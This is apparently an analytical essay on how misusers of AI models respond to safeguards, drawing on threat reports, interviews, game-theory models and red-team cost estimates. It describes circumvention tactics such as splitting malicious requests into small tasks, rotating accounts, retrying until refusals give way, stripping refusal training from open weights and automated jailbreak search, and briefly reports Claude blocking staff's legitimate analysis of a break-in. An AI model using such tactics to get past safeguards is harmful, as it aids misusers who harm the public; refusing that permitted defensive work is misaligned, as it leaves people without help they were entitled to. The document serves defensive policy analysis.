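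Claude refused nine out of ten of the malware developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into small web-development tasks. The group in Yemen also hid its purpose and spread its work over many sessions, and Anthropic blocked many but not all of its requests. The report doesn't establish whether the group adopted these tactics after a refusal or planned them from the beginning, as an experienced misuser who expects a refusal might.

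The evidence on changing accounts has a similar gap. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, the Iranian surveillance units had 16 between them, and the malware developer used free accounts across 16 organisations. Anthropic says that the person in Bangladesh was avoiding usage limits and detection, which is adaptation to account-level controls rather than to a refusal.

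Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 interviews in north-east Nigeria with 27 former members of the armed group Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They said refusals were manageable because selected users had learned to work around restrictions, asked outside trainers for help when a model refused, and moved to another account when a developer blocked theirs or it became risky to use.

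Both main factions had specialist AI units that managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Lower-ranking fighters generally had to pass their questions up to these units. One reported training session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. A group like this can be adaptive even if most of its members know nothing about jailbreaks, because a few trained people put questions to the models for everyone else.

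Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or test whether its methods would work against the latest safeguards. The interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), and they rely on former members' memories. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as saying that users had got round "some safeguards". The accounts are therefore good evidence that users persisted, but not that they had a reliable way past every refusal.

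There is less evidence that refusals make misusers change models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes a growing number of cases in which people seemed to use several models, and the 2026 report of the same title adds that they may use different ones at different points in an operation. But someone may use a second model because it can make videos, for example, rather than because the first one refused. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* recounts a clearer case, though it involves the victim of an attack. After a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, its staff tried to analyse the attack with Claude. The safeguards blocked the work, so the staff ran an openly available model on their own machines, which misusers can also do.

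A refusal may also stop one task without ending the operation it belongs to. ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations.

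### How much of the defences do attackers see?

Real misusers seem to respond mainly to the defences that get in their way. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, for example, so people working for three Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location. But they apparently did not adapt to Anthropic's monitoring, since they repeatedly named their locations, employers and roles in conversations with Claude, which helped Anthropic identify them.

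Attackers can also waste effort on defences they can't get past. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. The attacker in Zhuang and Bier's model knows the strength of every defence, so wouldn't have tried any of them.

These examples weaken one argument for deterrence. Monitoring that misusers don't notice can still catch them, but it can't deter them. A developer that wants to deter people would have to make the risk of suspension or identification visible.

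Some misusers adapt in ways that help them deceive readers and social media companies but don't affect whether a model refuses. People whom OpenAI caught in 2025 had been removing well-known signs of AI writing from their text, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025).

### Why attackers keep using old methods

The best evidence on how attackers weigh effort against gain comes from ordinary cybercrime. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) studies criminals who attack huge numbers of computers at once. These criminals need exploits, code that takes advantage of a weakness in software. A new exploit takes a lot of work to build, while an old one takes almost none to keep using. Allodi and colleagues therefore expected attackers to put off building a new exploit as long as the old one brought in enough.

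In their model, an attacker postpones a new exploit if

$$\frac{C}{rN}>\frac{\delta}{\lambda+\delta}\,\Delta\theta$$

Here $C$ is the cost of building the exploit, $r$ is the revenue from each computer, $N$ is the number of target computers and $\Delta\theta$ is the extra share of them that the exploit would reach. Owners patch their computers at rate $\lambda$, and the discount rate $\delta$ (not Cliff's delta here) measures how much less the attacker values later income.

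Suppose an exploit costs \$10,000 and there are a million computers worth \$1 each. The left side is then 0.01, and if $\lambda$ is four times $\delta$, the attacker waits unless the exploit would reach at least another 5% of the computers. A second exploit for the same version of the same software reaches no new computers, so the attacker has no reason to build it yet.

Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software. As expected, attackers mostly used one exploit per software version and preferred weaknesses that were easy to exploit. When two attacks came 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. An earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that an exploit lasted about two years before a new one replaced it.

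The one clear exception supports the theory. Attackers used two exploits against the same version of Internet Explorer, but the second took almost no extra work to build because its code was essentially a rearrangement of the first.

The data are from 2013 or earlier and don't identify individual attackers. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that only a few people have the skill to write exploits. They also distinguish mass attackers from the much smaller number of groups that study a valuable target and tailor an attack to it.

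Similar habits appear in recent AI misuse. The criminal who wanted the unreleased Claude model found one way into an AI company, then used it with small changes against about thirty others in four days. According to Anthropic, none of the cyber operations it described depended on an entirely new technique. The assumption that attackers pick the best method is therefore too strong, as they often settle for one that is good enough.

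A work-averse attacker can look like a fixed-effort one for years, because the two behave differently only when their usual method stops working. The work-averse attacker then looks for a new method, while the fixed-effort one fails. A developer can't tell them apart while they keep reusing the same jailbreak, but it could block the jailbreak and record what those accounts do next.

Jailbreaks probably don't keep working as long as software exploits do. Millions of computer owners install patches at different times, and it can take more than six months to protect 90% of vulnerable systems. A developer that runs its own model can block a jailbreak for every user at once. Misusers of these models may therefore have to adapt or give up much more often than the criminals in Symantec's data.

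### Do attackers stop when it no longer pays?

This assumption is the hardest to test because deterred attackers leave few records. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger cyber safeguards than the models that misusers used. Deterrence could explain this, but so could limited availability. Mythos was never on general sale, and Fable was available for only about two months of the period, according to Vauda's dates. Misusers may also have stayed with older models because those were good enough, or used the newer ones without Anthropic noticing.

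Suspending an account doesn't reliably make people stop. Anthropic expects the fake-news producer in Bangladesh to try to open new accounts, and OpenAI's 2025 report describes the return of an influence operation that probably came from Russia. But both companies are more likely to notice people who come back than people who leave for good.

### Who is missing from the records?

Published cases are a selected sample, because a developer has to detect the misuse and then decide it is worth describing. Anthropic (2025) describes a dedicated team that looks for sophisticated cases, and Anthropic warns in its 2026 report that the cases aren't typical.

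An example with invented numbers shows how published cases can overstate the share of misusers who adapt. Suppose 950 misusers give up after a refusal and 50 adapt. If the developer writes about one of those who give up and one in five of those who adapt, 10 of its 11 published cases involve adaptive misusers, although they are only 5% of the total. If half of the adaptive misusers escaped detection and the developer wrote about one in five of the rest, they would still account for five of the six published cases. Readers couldn't tell from the published cases how many misusers give up or how many escape detection.

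Larger samples reduce only part of the problem. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. But they included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they note that better detection may explain some of the increase. Their analysis covers what people asked for but not what they did after a refusal.

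There is some direct evidence that developers' detection systems miss misuse. Two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's 2026 report were discovered after outside tips, one from people investigating the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and one from OpenAI. A developer could use such tips to estimate how much it misses. If outsiders reported 20 operations and its own systems had already flagged only five of them, it could infer that it misses about three-quarters of similar operations. The estimate would still leave out operations skilled enough to evade both the developer and outsiders.

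Juelich's interviews are valuable because they didn't depend on a developer catching anyone. They have a selection problem too, since they include only former members of a single movement who agreed to talk. But they support the threat reports on the main point, that organised groups try again after a refusal.

### Which misusers are adaptive?

Casual misusers probably come closest to the fixed-effort attacker. The public conversations are consistent with this, although they don't show whether a person gave up or was never serious. State-linked groups, businesses that sell influence campaigns and trained terrorist units most resemble the adaptive attacker, though they know less about the defences than the models assume. Criminals who attack at scale fall between the two, because they keep using one method while it works and replace it when it fails.

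Adaptive attackers may be a small minority of misusers and still account for most of the harm. Suppose each of the 50 adaptive attackers in the invented example succeeds 20 times as often as each of the other 950. The adaptive attackers would then make 51% of the successful attacks. The probability $q$ in the allocation models refers to the attack that the developer is preparing for, so a developer should estimate it by counting attacks, weighted by harm if possible, rather than people.

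### How automation could make more attackers adaptive

AI could reduce the effort that currently keeps many attackers with their old methods. Vauda describes a simple formula from a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues, *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*:

$$\text{value}=(\text{profit per victim}\times\text{victims})-\text{cost of finding and building the exploit}$$

Suppose a little-used program has 1,000 users, and an attacker could make \$10 from each. An exploit that costs \$50,000 would lose \$40,000, so nobody would build it. If the cost fell to \$2,000, the same attack would make a profit of \$8,000. Vauda reports that Claude Mythos Preview built a working exploit for a known weakness in Linux for less than \$2,000 in about a day.

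Cheaper exploits also make it worthwhile to change methods more often. In the work-averse example, if a new exploit costs \$1,000 instead of \$10,000, it has to reach only another 0.5% of computers, rather than 5%, to be worthwhile. Allodi and colleagues point out that as this cost approaches zero, their attacker becomes the all-powerful attacker of traditional security models, who exploits every weakness.

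The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. AISI's experts spent an estimated \$700 worth of time finding one. If an automated tool could find a similar jailbreak for \$50, the search would become worthwhile for everyone who values success at between \$50 and \$700. They wouldn't need any new skill, because the tool would read the refusals and revise the prompts for them. The limits on human ingenuity that Creo and colleagues suggest would no longer apply.

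Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that already automates its response to a different kind of defence, security products that detect malware. The group's AI agents checked whether these products detected its malware and, if any did, rebuilt and retested it until none did. The operators didn't have to decide each time whether another attempt was worth their effort.

Skill may already matter less than it used to. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between banned users' technical sophistication and the rest of their risk score, so sophistication accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The score is Anthropic's own and the sample isn't representative, but the result fits the idea that AI lets less skilled people run more dangerous operations.

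Automated searches produce many failed requests. A developer can look for this pattern and suspend the accounts, so the attacker has to pay for replacement accounts as well as computation. Stolen access reduces both costs. One activist hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on other people's access keys, so the owners were billed and the requests appeared to come from them. The price of a query is a poor guide to what it costs attackers like this to break a model.

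## If one developer hardens its model, do attackers go elsewhere?

An attacker who can't get past one developer's safeguards can try another company's model. A developer can therefore reduce misuse of its own model without reducing misuse overall. This affects how much each developer is likely to spend on hardening, and how much that spending reduces overall misuse.

### Several defenders and one attack

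Game theorists have studied groups in which each member chooses its own protection. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) models agents who share confidential documents. Each of $n$ agents starts with one document, and copies may spread to the others through a network of contacts. An attacker then targets one agent and, if the attack succeeds, steals every document that agent holds. An agent can therefore lose its document through an attack on another agent that holds a copy, however well it protects itself.

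Each agent chooses a security level $q$, the probability that an attack on it would fail, at a cost of $\alpha q^2/2$. Let $D$ be the average number of documents an agent ends up holding, including its own. It ranges from 1, if no agent shares anything, to $n$, if every agent holds every document.

If the attack hits an agent at random, each agent chooses

$$q=\frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

but the best level for the group is

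$$q=\frac{D}{\alpha n}$$

Each agent considers only how well its security protects its own document, but that security protects $D$ documents on average. Agents therefore spend too little on security whenever they share anything.

A strategic attacker sees every agent's security and picks the target accordingly. In the model, aiming at one agent costs the attacker more than spreading the risk evenly, and $\omega$ measures how much more. Each agent now chooses

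$$q=\frac{(n-D)D+\omega}{(n-D)D+\alpha n\omega}$$

This is higher than under random attack unless everyone holds everything. Extra security now also makes the attacker more likely to choose someone else, so each agent tries not to be the weakest. Since they all do the same, nobody succeeds in diverting the attacker, and each is still attacked with probability $1/n$.

The table applies these formulas to five agents, with $\alpha$ and $\omega$ both equal to 1.

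| Documents held, $D$ | Chosen under random attack | Chosen under strategic attack | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

When the agents share little, a strategic attacker pushes them into an arms race. With no sharing at all, their combined losses and spending are about 35% higher than necessary. When they share a lot, they spend too little against either kind of attacker, but they do better against the strategic one. At $D=4$, the total cost per agent is 0.51 under strategic attack and 0.66 under random attack, because the fear of being the weakest offsets some of the underspending.

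De Witte and colleagues prove that the best level of protection for the group is the same for both kinds of attack, but only in networks that look the same from every agent's position, such as a ring. In such a network the group should protect everyone equally. The attacker then has no reason to prefer one target over another, so each agent is as likely to be attacked as it would be by chance. The fraud and hacking example lacked this symmetry, so the right split depended on the kind of threat. AI models differ a great deal in what they can do and how well developers protect them, so the result probably doesn't apply to them either.

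*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) gives similar results in a second model, where attacks spread from agent to agent like a computer virus. An agent that resists the attack also protects the agents it would have reached through them. In symmetric networks, agents spend too little on security if the attack is random, but may spend too much if it is strategic. The excess can be small. In an example with two linked agents, each chooses a security level of 0.66 when 0.63 would be best for both.

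Agents spend too little on security when the attacker finds it hard to aim, because the attack is then almost random, and too much when aiming is easy enough. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that in less regular networks, some agents spend less against a strategic attacker than against a random one, because of where their own security would steer the attack. An attacker's ability to choose targets therefore doesn't always make every agent spend more.

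People who misuse AI can probably find a weakly protected model with little effort. Anyone with a few accounts can compare how different models respond to a request, and can use public rankings of safeguards to decide where to start.

### Who bears the loss?

In both games, the agent that is attacked suffers the loss. When someone misuses an AI model, the victims are mostly outsiders, so the developer may bear only a small part of the damage.

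The formula for strategic attack can be adapted to this, although what follows is an inference and not a result that de Witte and colleagues obtained. Suppose there are five developers, $D=1$, and each developer bears only a share $s$ of the loss from a successful attack on its model. Each then chooses

$$q=\frac{5s}{5+4s}$$

while the best level for everyone, counting the outsiders, is still 0.20. A developer that bears the whole loss chooses 0.56, which is far too much. One that bears a tenth of it chooses 0.09, less than half of what it should. The switch from overspending to underspending comes when the developer's share falls to about 24%. That figure belongs to this example, but the direction is general. The less of the loss a developer bears, the less it has to gain from either stopping an attack or sending it to a competitor.

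A disaster involving one company's model could bring distrust or strict regulation on all AI companies. Like shared documents, this would make underspending more likely. Both games also assume that an attack always comes. If enough protection would make the attacker give up altogether, some of the spending that looks excessive in these games would be worthwhile.

Developers who neglect safeguards mainly because others suffer the consequences would leave known weaknesses unfixed. FAR.AI's results seem to fit this pattern. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness the testers found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. This doesn't prove underspending, since nobody outside the companies knows what the fixes would have cost.

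### An example with two models

Suppose an attacker could make \$10,000 by misusing one model or \$8,000 by misusing another, and needs only one of them. Each model costs \$300 to break at first, and hardening raises that to \$14,200. The payoffs are invented, but the \$300 is close to FAR.AI's estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the \$14,200 is close to its lower bound for the models it couldn't break.

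| Breaking costs, first and second model | Profit from the first | Profit from the second | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$300 and \$300 | \$9,700 | \$7,700 | Attacks the first |
| \$14,200 and \$300 | −\$4,200 | \$7,700 | Attacks the second |
| \$300 and \$14,200 | \$9,700 | −\$6,200 | Attacks the first |
| \$14,200 and \$14,200 | −\$4,200 | −\$6,200 | Gives up |

If only the first developer hardens its model, the attacker's profit falls by about a fifth, from \$9,700 to \$7,700. The first developer sees the attacks on its model stop and may conclude that it has solved the problem.

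Most of that hardening was also unnecessary to make the attacker switch models. If model $i$ is worth $V_i$ and costs $b_i$ to break, the attacker's profit is the largest $V_i-b_i$, or zero if none is positive. The attacker leaves the first model once its breaking cost passes \$2,300, because the second is then more profitable. Raising the cost further, to \$14,200, makes no difference while the second model stays cheap to break.

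The second developer's decision depends even more on the first developer's. Hardening the second model alone has no effect, since the attacker wasn't using it. Once the first model is hard to break, hardening the second removes the attacker's remaining \$7,700 of profit. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (Leduc and Momot, 2017) describes a similar situation in airport security. An airport's equipment protects it against dangerous bags checked in there but not against those that another airport let through, so its investment is worth more when others invest too. Leduc and Momot warn that such situations can lead to coordination failures. AI developers that care about total harm could likewise each wait for the others to act, which is a reason for a shared minimum level of protection. FAR.AI has proposed one made up entirely of defences that some developers already use.

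The example has a single attacker who can use either model. Suppose instead that there are 100 attackers, and 30 of them have plans that only the first model is capable enough to help with. Hardening that model stops those 30 and sends the other 70 to the second model. The attackers' combined profit falls by 44%, from \$970,000 to \$539,000. The harm they do may fall by a different proportion. If the 30 have much more destructive plans than the rest, hardening one model could prevent most of the damage even though most of the attackers carry on.

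### How good are the substitutes?

A misuser can often find a weaker target easily. FAR.AI's figures for the cost of breaking four leading models ranged from \$58 to more than \$14,200. All four are closed models, which people can use only through a service that somebody controls, so their developers could still improve the weak ones.

Open-weight models are harder to deal with because anyone can download their parameters (the weights), run them on private computers and modify them. The developer can't monitor those copies, ban their users or withdraw them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) notes that people with access to the weights can also often undo refusal training easily. If the second model in the two-model example were open-weight, its breaking cost would stay low permanently, and the first developer could never cut the attacker's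 profit by more than about a fifth.

How useful an open-weight model is to a misuser then depends on how far it trails the best closed models. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it hacked as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives a similar result. It puts the model, released in June, level with a closed model from February on hacking and one from the previous December overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the hacking gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

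The newest results are for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that its general ability was 93 days behind that of the best closed models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that it attacked three new simulated networks about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Moonshot released the model four months after Mythos 5 and published its weights a month later. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same since July, while open models have become more capable.

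These estimates depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 benchmarks and found a gap of eight to ten months on private ones but four to six months on public ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests, in which case the shorter estimates may be too short.

A gap in months also doesn't show how much less an attacker can do with a model that is behind. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July tests, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 recent weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never took full control, while the best models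 did so for 20 on average. Closed models had improved abruptly that spring, so even a short delay made a large difference.

Attackers may prefer a sufficiently capable open-weight model even before anyone hardens the closed ones. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about \$85 with the comparable Claude models, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open-weight models' safeguards were only a small obstacle. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests but none of its ten exploit-building tasks, which had no openly malicious framing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

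There is less evidence about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. In August 2025 OpenAI trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the resulting model still did worse than the company's closed model o3, which was below OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk. Open-weight models have improved a lot since then, so this is weak evidence about the current ones. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

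### Can open-weight models resist tampering?

If developers could build safeguards into a model's weights that survived tampering, attackers would have fewer places to go. The most promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and attackers have no trained refusal to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with about 7 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. Earlier methods had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

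This is a big improvement, but it is still cheap to overcome. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the whole attack needs about

$$6\times(7\times10^9)\times(3\times10^8)\approx1.3\times10^{19}$$

operations. A single modern data-centre chip can do that in less than a day, which would cost at most a few hundred dollars in rent. The attacker also has to find suitable text and know how to train a model, and larger models would cost more to retrain. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a prompt, however. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software is largely the same as the knowledge needed to write and repair it.

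### How much crime moves elsewhere?

Criminologists have measured displacement for decades, and it is usually far from complete. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, for example with better locks, lighting or cameras. The evaluations had looked for displacement 574 times, counting different places, times, targets and methods separately, and found it in 26% of cases. In 27% they found the opposite, with crime also falling beyond what the project had covered. Where studies allowed a comparison, the amount of crime that moved to nearby areas was generally smaller than the amount prevented.

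Car theft is a closer match for the two-model example. From 1971, manufacturers in Britain fitted steering locks to new cars. Mayhew and colleagues found in *Crime as Opportunity* (1976) that thieves then stole fewer new cars and more of the older ones without locks. West Germany had required locks on both old and new cars in the early 1960s, which left thieves few cars without them, and car theft there fell sharply.

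Terrorists have also switched to other kinds of attack. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found that after airports began using metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose, as did assassinations. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced attacks on the buildings but led to more assassinations in the long run.

Displacement is probably more common between AI models than it was, on average, in the crime studies. A burglar who moves to another district has to learn new streets and routines, but a misuser can paste the same request into another chatbot within a minute. FAR.AI argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several. The threat reports rarely show whether a refusal made someone change models, so nobody knows how many switch. Casual misusers may well give up, as many would-be thieves do, but organised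 groups have more to gain from switching.

Attackers who switch to an equally capable closed model still risk detection, because each attempt gives another developer a chance to notice. If they switch to an open-weight model instead, defenders lose information, because no developer can see what attackers ask a model running on their own computers. Hardening a closed model can therefore reduce what its developer learns about attackers.

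### Does hardening the strongest model still help?

FAR.AI believes safety depends largely on the weakest of the leading models that attackers can reach. If one of them is easy to break and good enough for the attacker's purpose, hardening the others changes little. This is hard to dispute for ordinary fraud or propaganda, where a six-month-old model is probably almost as useful as the latest one.

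AISI's argument about the gap supports the other side. Until open-weight models catch up, defenders with access to the best closed models have a chance to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Open-weight models matched the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 about five months after Anthropic released it. Open-weight developers can extend the delay a little. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation with outside security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

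The value of a few months' delay depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose computer owners fix a weakness on 90% of vulnerable machines in six months, repairing the same fraction of the remaining machines each month. About 22% would still be vulnerable after four months, and about 7% after seven. The extra three months would cut the number of exposed machines by about two-thirds. The same delay would help much less against a danger that defenders can't fix in that time, such as most biological threats, unless governments used it to prepare in other ways.

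The two views mostly disagree about which alternative an attacker would use. Hardening one model delays attackers until a model that is easy to misuse becomes equally capable. If the best alternative is an open-weight model, the gap in hacking ability has recently been about four to seven months. If a competitor offers an equally capable closed model that anyone can break for a few hundred dollars, hardening the first model causes no delay until the competitor hardens its own.

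## Can red-team results be turned into an estimate of harm avoided?

Red-teamers measure a safeguard by the hours or dollars it takes to get past it. To decide what hardening is worth, a developer has to convert that figure into an estimate of the harm avoided. This requires assumptions about how many people would try to misuse the model, how long they would keep trying and what they could do without it. Some developers and outside researchers have begun to do this, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

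*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the most detailed public methods as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The example concerns an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm.

### From red-team hours to expected damage

The attackers in this safety case are novices, with little or no relevant experience and less than \$30,000 to spend. Only projects that last more than two weeks count as attempts, because Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody could succeed faster. The developer first measures how much the safeguards would slow these people down:

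1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order they like. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards.
3. The red-teamers keep their accounts even when the system would have banned them, but each ban adds time to their score. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get a new account.
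4. The developer plots the number of requests each red-teamer has fulfilled against the time spent, then combines these curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

The result is $E(r)$, the time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests. The developer then uses an "uplift model" to work out the expected damage per year:

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$, which earlier stood for effort, is the number of attempts per year, and $D$ is the damage from each success. The function $f(t)$ describes how much time different attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt of length $t$ succeeds. The integral is therefore the average chance of success.

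The developer calculates $R$ with three different versions of $p$: one for no assistant, one for an assistant without safeguards and one for an assistant with them. (The printed formula for the case without an assistant contains the wrong version of $p$, but the definitions make the intention clear.) The uplift is the damage with the protected assistant minus the damage with no assistant. Safeguards enter through

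$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the number of requests an attacker would make per day without safeguards. After $r$ requests, the attacker has made the same progress in either case, but the safeguards have added $E(r)$ to the time it took.

Under the decision rule, the developer releases the assistant only if the uplift is below a threshold chosen in advance. After release, the red team keeps looking for jailbreaks, and the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate crosses the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly removed all protection. The risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response looked fast enough. They accept that the argument is much harder to make for harms that need only a few requests.

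### A worked example

The following numbers are only illustrative. Ten novices a year attempt an attack, and each success does \$1 billion of damage. Six give up after one month, three after three months and one after nine months. With other tools alone, the chance of success after $t$ months is $0.01t^2$ percent, and with an unprotected assistant it is twenty times as high. The $t^2$ term represents a project with several stages, in which the first weeks achieve little.

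Without safeguards, an attacker would make two requests a day to the assistant, so ten requests would take five days. Getting past the safeguards adds a day per request, so the same ten requests take 15 days and the whole project goes three times as slowly. In three months, the attacker gets only as far as they would have in one month without safeguards. Because the chance of success is proportional to the square of the attacker's progress, it falls to a ninth.

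| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts per year | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.09% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 9 months | 1 | 0.81% | 16.2% | 1.8% |
| **Expected damage per year** | | \$11 million | \$228 million | \$25 million |

The safeguards reduce the expected damage added by the assistant from \$217 million to \$14 million a year, so they avoid \$203 million a year. If the threshold is \$20 million, the developer can release the assistant only with its safeguards. About 70% of the remaining damage comes from the one attacker who persists for nine months.

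More hardening could avoid at most another \$14 million. Once each request takes about 1.7 days, the assistant is no more useful to an attacker than other tools. Beyond that point, the formula gives less damage than there would be with no assistant, because it assumes attackers keep using the assistant. A sensible attacker would go back to the other tools, so the uplift should never be less than zero.

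### Do these attackers respond to the defences?

Most parts of the attacker-defender model have a counterpart in the uplift model:

| Attacker-defender model | Uplift model |
|---|---|
| Loss from a successful attack, $L$ | Damage per success, $D$ |
| Attacker's effort | Time the attacker will spend, drawn from $f(t)$ |
| Value of success to the attacker, $V$ | No separate term; people who value success more presumably spend longer |
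| Strength of the defence | Time to get past the safeguards, $E(r)$ |
| Defender's spending, $d$ | No term |

The uplift model has no spending term, so a developer can use it to estimate the value of a stronger safeguard but not to judge whether that value exceeds the cost. The developer would have to find out separately how much each extra hour of $E(r)$ costs to produce.

The bigger difference is that the attackers' total effort is fixed. They may change their methods, since $E(r)$ comes from red-teamers who learn as they go, but each attacker has a certain amount of time and uses all of it, however strong the safeguards are. Safeguards therefore reduce how far attackers get in the project before their time runs out, but don't cause anyone to give up early.

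The estimate can shift a great deal if attackers change their plans. If the nine-month attacker responds to the delay by working for 27 months, that attacker's chance of success returns to 16.2%, and the uplift rises from \$14 million to \$158 million. If all ten attackers found the assistant too much trouble and went back to other tools, the uplift would be zero.

The estimate also assumes a fixed number of attempts, although a helpful assistant might attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If an unprotected assistant doubled the number of attempts and safeguards kept the newcomers away, the safeguards would avoid \$431 million in harm rather than \$203 million.

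*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, which models nine kinds of AI-assisted hacking, multiplies the frequency of attacks by their chance of success and the harm from each success. It splits frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, so the model can represent AI's effect on either. But a reader objected in a comment on the paper that the number of attacks may rise sharply once an attack becomes very profitable, and that defenders will respond when their losses grow. Splitting frequency doesn't solve this unless the analysts also estimate how each part would change in response to profits and defenses.

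Changing the baseline can account for displacement. If attackers can easily misuse another company's assistant, "no assistant" should mean "no assistant from this developer". In the worked example, if the other assistant gives attackers half the chance of success that the unprotected one would, the baseline damage is \$114 million and hardening avoids only the other \$114 million. If the other assistant helps attackers as much as the unprotected one would, hardening avoids no damage.

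### Anthropic's argument without a risk figure

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) uses similar reasoning but doesn't calculate the expected damage. It covers models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company concluded that nobody could base an estimate of this risk on solid real-world statistics, so it set a qualitative goal of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them.

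Anthropic assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and therefore a universal jailbreak that kept working. To see how hard such a jailbreak was to find, it tested an earlier version of its classifiers in a public contest with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Each of the four took at least 33 hours, and their average was 50.

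That average gives one measured point on $E(r)$, about six hours per question, but it covers only the people who succeeded. The other 335 spent time without finding a universal jailbreak, so the expected effort for a typical attacker was higher. Clymer and colleagues' proposed method would include these people's curves too.

Anthropic also estimated that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often, because it expected to notice and fix them quickly. If an attacker needed help on 30 separate days and could get it only when such a jailbreak was available, the project would take 150 to 300 days. Someone who saved up questions for those days would lose much less time. Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might get a useful plan in one short session and carry it out alone, which would make the delay almost irrelevant.

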